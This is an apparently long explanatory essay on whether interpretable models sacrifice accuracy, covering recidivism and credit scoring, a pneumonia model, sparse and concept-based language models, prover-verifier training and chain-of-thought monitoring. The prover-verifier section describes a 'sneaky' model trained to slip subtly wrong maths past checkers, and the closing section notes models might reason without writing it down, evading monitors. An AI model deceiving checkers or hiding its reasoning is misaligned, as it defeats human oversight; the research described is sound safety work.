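American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to help decide who gets bail or parole. It estimates how likely a person is to be arrested again and uses more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin says that a list of three rules is just as accurate. A program called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of if-then rules, found it in the data:

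*Predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise predict no arrest.*

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid made a similar comparison in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), using records of about 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS was right for 65.4% of them. A logistic regression using only age and number of previous convictions was right for 66.8%, and a more flexible, nonlinear model using seven inputs was right for 65.2%.

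The tie with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it seems that simple models can match complex ones. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, point out that COMPAS is closed because a company owns it, and its documentation suggests that it isn't too complex to understand. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how little COMPAS's extra questions add than of what a complex model could do. The simple models were also trained on defendants from the same county, an advantage COMPAS may not have had. Dressel and Farid's nonlinear model is a better test of whether complexity helps, and it did no better than the simple models.

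All these models were wrong about a third of the time. Most of what determines who will be arrested again is missing from the data, and no method can infer it from age and past crimes.

When accuracy is about equal, other differences matter more. Rudin reports that typing errors are common in COMPAS surveys. If each of 130 answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a survey contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. The rule list has only three rules, which a clerk can check quickly. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The rule list ignores it too, but anyone who read the list would see that.

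COMPAS also provides an example of an unfaithful explanation. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model can predict the scores from race even if COMPAS never uses it. She doesn't claim to know that COMPAS is fair, but argues that people could settle such a dispute much more easily if they could read the formula.

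### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO released anonymous data, in 23 columns, on about 10,000 people who had applied for credit secured on their homes. It invited teams to build an opaque model that predicted who would fall seriously behind on payments, and then to explain the model. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead. It sorted the columns into small groups, scored each group and combined the scores, so an applicant could see which part of their history had counted against them.

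Rudin says that experiments with this newer FICO data showed no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, just as Hoadley had found. She is reporting partly on her own group's work, but the result isn't surprising, because credit analysts had spent decades working out what to record about a borrower. The data already included summaries such as how often a person had paid late. A neural network's main advantage is finding useful combinations of raw data, and FICO's analysts had already found many of them.

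People had also done much of this work for Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, but a neural network still learned a great deal that they had missed.

### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma

In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana worked on the project and returned to it with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The best early model was a neural network with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

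AUC stands for "area under the curve". It is the probability that, for a randomly chosen patient who died and a randomly chosen survivor, the model gave the higher risk to the one who died, with ties counting as half. For example, if two patients who died had predicted risks of 30% and 10%, and three survivors had 20%, 5% and 5%, the model puts five of the six possible pairs in the right order, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect model scores 1.

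The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. Another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. A model that labelled them low-risk could have led a hospital to send them home. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

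Caruana and his colleagues later trained additive models on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients. One version also included a small table for each of some selected pairs of columns:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

A person can still plot each single column as a curve and each pair as a coloured map. The researchers also tested the method on a much larger problem, predicting who would return to hospital within 30 days.

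| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Boosted trees add up the predictions of many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The additive model with pairs scored highest on pneumonia and nearly tied with boosted trees on the larger problem.

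The additive model had also learned the asthma rule, but as a separate term, so doctors could see it and remove it or change its value. They could also question other odd terms, such as a lower risk for patients with chest pain or heart disease, which may have the same cause.

Removing the asthma term would probably lower the model's AUC, because the test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients, so the rule predicts their deaths correctly. The edited model would still be safer to use. An opaque model's advantage on such a test can therefore come partly from patterns that people would delete if they could see them. Chess programs have this problem less, because developers test them by having them play the game they are meant to win.

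Reading a model helps only with faults that the reader recognises. A doctor would notice if a model treated asthma as harmless for a patient with pneumonia, because any doctor knows it is dangerous. The same doctor could easily miss a false pattern in a blood test that doctors seldom think about.

### The gap across many tables

Single cases may be unusual, and the researchers who publish them often want to make a point. Comparisons across many data sets usually find that opaque models perform slightly better.

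Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues' *Trade-off Between Accuracy and Interpretability for Predictive In Silico Modeling* (2011) compared readable and opaque methods on 16 classification tasks from drug research. The opaque methods, which included ensembles that combine many models, were generally more accurate, but the difference was often limited.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, give more exact figures. They were studying post-hoc explanations and needed readable models for comparison. On eight classification tables, covering subjects such as heart disease, spam and wine quality, the average results were these:

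| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average of four opaque models | 0.917 |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 0.900 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

Allowing curves instead of straight lines closed half the gap between the linear model and the opaque ones. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the rest to interactions, in which the effect of one column depends on the value of another. Adding terms for pairs of columns, as Caruana's group did, might close some of the remaining gap.

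A difference of 0.017 means that out of 1,000 pairs, the additive model puts 100 in the wrong order and the opaque models 83, so the additive model makes a fifth more mistakes of this kind. The gap would be larger if the additive model were compared with the best opaque model for each table, because 0.917 is an average over four opaque models. Selbæk and Hammer also left out tables made up mostly of yes-or-no columns, including one on credit, so their results may not carry over to data of that kind.

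The same experiment tested the popular compromise of using the opaque model and explaining it afterwards. Selbæk and Hammer turned explanations based on Shapley values into predictions by adding up the effect of each column. These predictions had an AUC of 0.895, slightly below the additive model's. A person who understands the opaque model only through such an explanation therefore learns no more about the outcome than they would from the additive model. The opaque model still predicts better, but the explanation leaves out what gives it that advantage.

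The largest comparison of additive models was more favourable to them. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven kinds of additive model against seven other common methods on 20 tables of data, using 68,500 training runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off for data in tables. An opaque model could still win on some tables, so this doesn't contradict Selbæk and Hammer.

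### What readable models cost

The most common practical objection to simple models is that someone has to find good columns. Hoadley's simplified example started with 24 numbers, the bills and payments of the past 12 months. Fair, Isaac's staff could turn such numbers into thousands of candidate columns, keep about a hundred and split the customers into about ten groups, each with its own scorecard. A company without that experience might get a better model sooner by training boosted trees on the raw numbers.

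Rudin replies that analysts have to prepare their data anyway, and that readable models help them do it. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records going back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the methods differed by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the simple models and point out mistakes, and correcting the data improved the predictions significantly. Readable models would have helped less without available engineers who knew a lot about the causes of the failures.

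The reader also has to understand what the columns mean. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, give the example of a bank that rejects a loan because of the applicant's "income" and "character". Most people understand income, but few could say how a bank measures character. The researchers asked people to rate how well they understood each column in two data sets, then chose columns that were both useful and easy to understand. They report that the resulting models were still accurate.

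Images and sound have no such columns. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a single pixel reveals nothing about why a program recognised a cat. An additive model with one curve per pixel would be decomposable in a sense but useless as an explanation. Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks developers can still build some readability into them without losing accuracy, for instance by having a network justify its answer by comparison with known examples. Her argument from noise doesn't apply here, though, because the correct label for a picture of a chair is always "chair".

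The most serious objection comes from medicine, where a small loss of accuracy can lead to deaths. If a readable test is wrong half a percentage point more often than an opaque one, it will misclassify 500 more people in every 100,000. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) notes that even one false negative or false positive can be too many in a high-stakes decision, and concludes that people should use interpretable models. But the same premise could equally support using whichever model makes fewer mistakes.

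Rudin's best reply is that accuracy on a fixed dataset doesn't guarantee accuracy in a hospital. Staff mistype entries, treatments change, and a pattern like the one for asthma can predict well in the data but lead to deaths once doctors act on it. Readable models make such faults easier to catch. That is a good reason to prefer the readable model when the measured accuracy gap is small, but not when it is large.

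Doboszewski and Elder argue that people can establish that an opaque method is reliable without understanding it, if they can check its results independently. Astronomers can compare images of a black hole made by several methods. Hospitals can run a trial in which some doctors use the model and others don't, and compare how many patients recover in each group. A trial could reveal a fault like the asthma rule even if nobody could read the model, but possibly only after the fault had harmed patients.

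### Why the same gap matters more in chess

A lender makes one decision about each applicant, and a mistake about one borrower doesn't affect the next, whereas a chess program makes dozens of decisions in each game and can lose it with a single bad one. Suppose two programs each make 60 moves a game, and one avoids a losing mistake on 99.5% of its moves and the other on 99%. The first gets through a game without such a mistake 74% of the time and the second 55% of the time. If a program loses when it alone makes a losing mistake, and all other games are draws, this difference of half a percentage point per move gives the better program a score of about 0.60 per game, or a lead of nearly 70 Elo points.

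Search makes errors in the evaluation even more harmful. A credit model scores whoever applies, but a chess program compares millions of positions and plays toward those with the best scores, so it tends to find the positions that its evaluation overrates. The opponent can then exploit the mistake for the rest of the game, much as the attacker exploited KataGo's misjudgment of rings of stones.

Chess also lacks the noise that helps simple models. Borrowers with identical records may behave differently, but a given chess position always has the same result with perfect play. Everything that determines that result is on the board or in the record of the game, so an evaluation can keep getting more accurate by using more of that information. In the Broward County data, a model using seven columns predicted no better than one using two.

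Finally, chess programmers can measure differences that would be too small to detect in most studies of people. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of about 67%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so an advantage of half a point would go undetected. The 60,000 games that tested Stockfish's first network measured its score to within about 0.3 percentage points. Stockfish's developers keep many changes with gains so small that a credit analyst would call two models equal if they differed by the same amount, but over several years these gains add up to a much stronger program.

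## Language models trained to be easier to understand

Nobody can build a language model like a credit scorecard, because text doesn't come in columns with plain meanings. A language model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Its average error is called its loss. A lower loss means that it gave higher probabilities to the tokens that came next, so loss can measure ability, much as Elo points do in chess. Some researchers have changed the network so that people can read parts of it, and others have trained models to write answers that people can check. In both cases they measured how much the change reduced the model's ability.

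### One neuron for each idea

Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is that the network represents more ideas than it has neurons, by spreading each idea over several neurons that other ideas also use. Researchers call this superposition. It works because most ideas are seldom needed at the same time. If this explanation is right, making a network easier to read by giving each neuron only one idea directly reduces the number of ideas it can represent.

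Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage sharing in models they trained at the AI company Anthropic. They changed the formula that a layer applies to its list of activations x:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. Multiplying each number by its share leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). An idea with its own neuron therefore keeps nearly its full strength, while an idea spread evenly over four neurons loses most of it.

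The neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. With an extra step that rescaled the activations, models of up to 50 billion weights performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

The researchers measured readability by spending a minute or two on each neuron, looking at the text that made it respond most strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of those responses. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model. With 60 neurons from each version, chance could easily produce a difference that small.

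The rescaling may also have let superposition back in. It enlarges lists of activations that the new formula has shrunk, so an idea spread over many neurons can survive in weak activations, which the test ignored. Elhage and colleagues later added a warning that their test was probably a poor guide for this reason. The version without rescaling, which lost performance, may have been the one that actually reduced superposition.

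### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI used a more drastic method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it hard for the model to spread an idea over many neurons.

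The researchers measured interpretability by how much of the network a simple task needs. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of neurons and other components that could perform the task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right choice. It froze everything else at its average activation, so the frozen parts carried no information about the example. The remaining components and their connections are called a circuit, and a circuit with fewer connections counts as more interpretable.

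A person can follow the whole computation in the circuit for quotation marks, which has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark, and another becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

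Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and uses two closing brackets if the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the circuit closes both correctly. After 40 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of only 0.05, so the circuit wrongly uses one closing bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, then found that the complete network made it on long lists. Ordinary networks of similar ability made it too. A probe could have shown that the network contained information about nesting, but not that it would fail in this way.

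### What the zeros cost

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same loss, but the two models had different numbers of weights. Among networks with the same total number of weights, including zeros, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits and a higher loss. The higher loss is consistent with Dziugaite and colleagues' inequality, since the sparse networks are a subset of all networks of that size.

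Larger networks improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size. When the researchers widened a network without adding nonzero weights, its loss fell and its circuits shrank. A wider network has more places to put the same number of connections, so training can produce better ones. Longer training also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

The main drawback of sparse models is the computing they need, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of ordinary models of similar ability, in both training and use. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. One common chip has hardware for this that is about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip, but a network with zeros scattered through it can't make good use of that hardware. The researchers think better software would help, but they doubt sparse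 models will ever be as efficient as ordinary ones.

They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. That is tiny for a language model, but Stockfish's first network had only about 10.5 million weights, so the size limit wouldn't rule out a sparse network for chess. However, a chess evaluation also has to be fast.

A small circuit can still take a lot of work to understand. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day studying each by hand. The main components of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simple description had another 1,217. Circuits for harder tasks still had components that did several jobs. There is some evidence that individual weights are readable too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports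 that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an explanation of their own, far more than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues also tried to avoid the loss of ability by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learning to translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar change in a second task had a weaker effect. The ordinary model keeps its full ability, but results from two simple tasks are little evidence of how well the sparse model explains the rest of what the ordinary model does.

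### A language model built around named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, released a much larger one in February 2026. The model has eight billion weights, and according to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens. Guide Labs' technical report on the model, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, followed in June.

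Most of Steerling-8B is an ordinary opaque network. Just before the output, the model splits the network's last list of activations, h, into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The named part is a weighted sum over a library of more than 33,000 concepts, which Guide Labs extracted from millions of documents. The unnamed part uses three times as many concepts, which the model found during training. The remainder is whatever the other two parts leave out. The score for each possible next token is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits exactly into contributions from individual concepts and the remainder. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at a time.

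The result resembles the table that Stockfish 11 could print, except that a person could also read Stockfish 11's code to see how it calculated each row. In Steerling-8B, a person can see how much a concept added to a token's score, but an opaque network calculated how strongly the concept applied. Stockfish's threat inputs work the other way around, since the inputs are named but the calculation after them is opaque.

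Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing in training. Steerling-8B had less training and also fills in blocks of hidden tokens instead of predicting one token after another, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of readability alone.

One training decision hurt the model's performance more than the concepts may have. In the second half of the main training, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Guide Labs traced the decline to hiding too many tokens. In a short follow-up trial, the model scored 28.0% when training hid about 80% of the tokens and 41.6% when the share varied evenly around 50%.

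For a better comparison, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, using amounts of computing that ranged over a factor of about 1,000. The concept layer made the models slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale. But these models were only partly readable, because some information bypassed the concepts. Guide Labs tried removing this remainder, but kept it because the models lost too much ability without it. By the end of the main training, concepts, including unnamed ones, accounted for about 0.85 of the prediction on a scale from 0 to 1.

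A user can also strengthen a concept directly to change what the model writes. Guide Labs tested this on 72 concepts before the final stage of training, and had another language model grade the text from 0 to 2:

| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Strengthening the concept | 1.07 | 0.97 |

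Strengthening a concept had slightly more effect than asking for it in words, but produced much worse text. About a third of the concepts did not become active at any strength. Guide Labs attributed this to the absence of such changes in training, and added them in the final stage.

### Solutions that people can check

If a model writes out a solution that is easy to check, a person doesn't need to understand the network to judge whether its answer is right. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI measured how much accuracy models lose when trained to write such solutions. They used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old.

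In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from less heavily trained models.

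The researchers then added a second, much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They told the large model, called the prover, to be either helpful or sneaky. The prover had to convince the verifier with correct solutions when helpful and with wrong solutions when sneaky.

The prover's reward was −1 if the verifier scored its solution at or below the average for that problem. Otherwise, the reward was the score minus the average, negated if the answer didn't suit the prover's role. For example, a wrong solution that scored 0.6 above average earned −0.6 for a helpful prover and +0.6 for a sneaky one. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so the old tricks stopped working.

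In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. An early sneaky solution had Shawna's age right, at 9, but gave 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly, which gave 75. A hurried reader is more likely to miss the second mistake. In a pilot test, people did get worse at spotting sneaky solutions from later rounds, but the researchers warn that the pilot had design flaws.

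In the main test, which was more careful, 75 people each judged a balanced mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, making almost 16,000 judgements in total. By the last round, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those from the model before this training. The helpful prover had also become more accurate, but it improved only half as much as a model rewarded for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at 60% and 80%, respectively.

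The training worked when the verifier had used about a thousandth as much computing as the prover. It became unstable, and the solutions degenerated, when the verifier was ten times smaller still. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read, perhaps because an equally capable prover can learn which mistakes the verifier will miss.

Twenty percentage points is a large loss, but Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their design exaggerated it. The prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, so its working had to be readable too. The helpful and sneaky provers were also one model with different instructions, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. The researchers suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training a second to write the explanation.

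### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kim and Lee tried that suggestion with smaller models. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then left it unchanged and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the results were these:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
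| One model trained to solve and convince | 22.3% |

Using the translator led to one fewer correct answer out of 1,024. The single model did far worse, but Kim and Lee point out that it could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain much of its low score.

The researchers observed that the text generally became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator also keeps the solver's wrong answers, about 43% of the total, so a reader still has to catch those.

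Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if it gives the same answer as the solver. This requirement is weaker than the one for explanations of chess networks, because the translator may present a valid argument that the solver never used. The translation is a post-hoc explanation that can help a reader check the answer without revealing how the solver found it.

### Written reasoning in current models

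Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, usually with the help of another model, to look for misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, found that this works better than watching only what a model does, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. Longer reasoning also takes more computing, so it can make a model slower even where it doesn't make it less accurate. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* warns that changes in training or further scaling could make the reasoning less informative. Stronger models may be able to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and keeping it readable could then mean using extra computing to write out steps they no longer need to.
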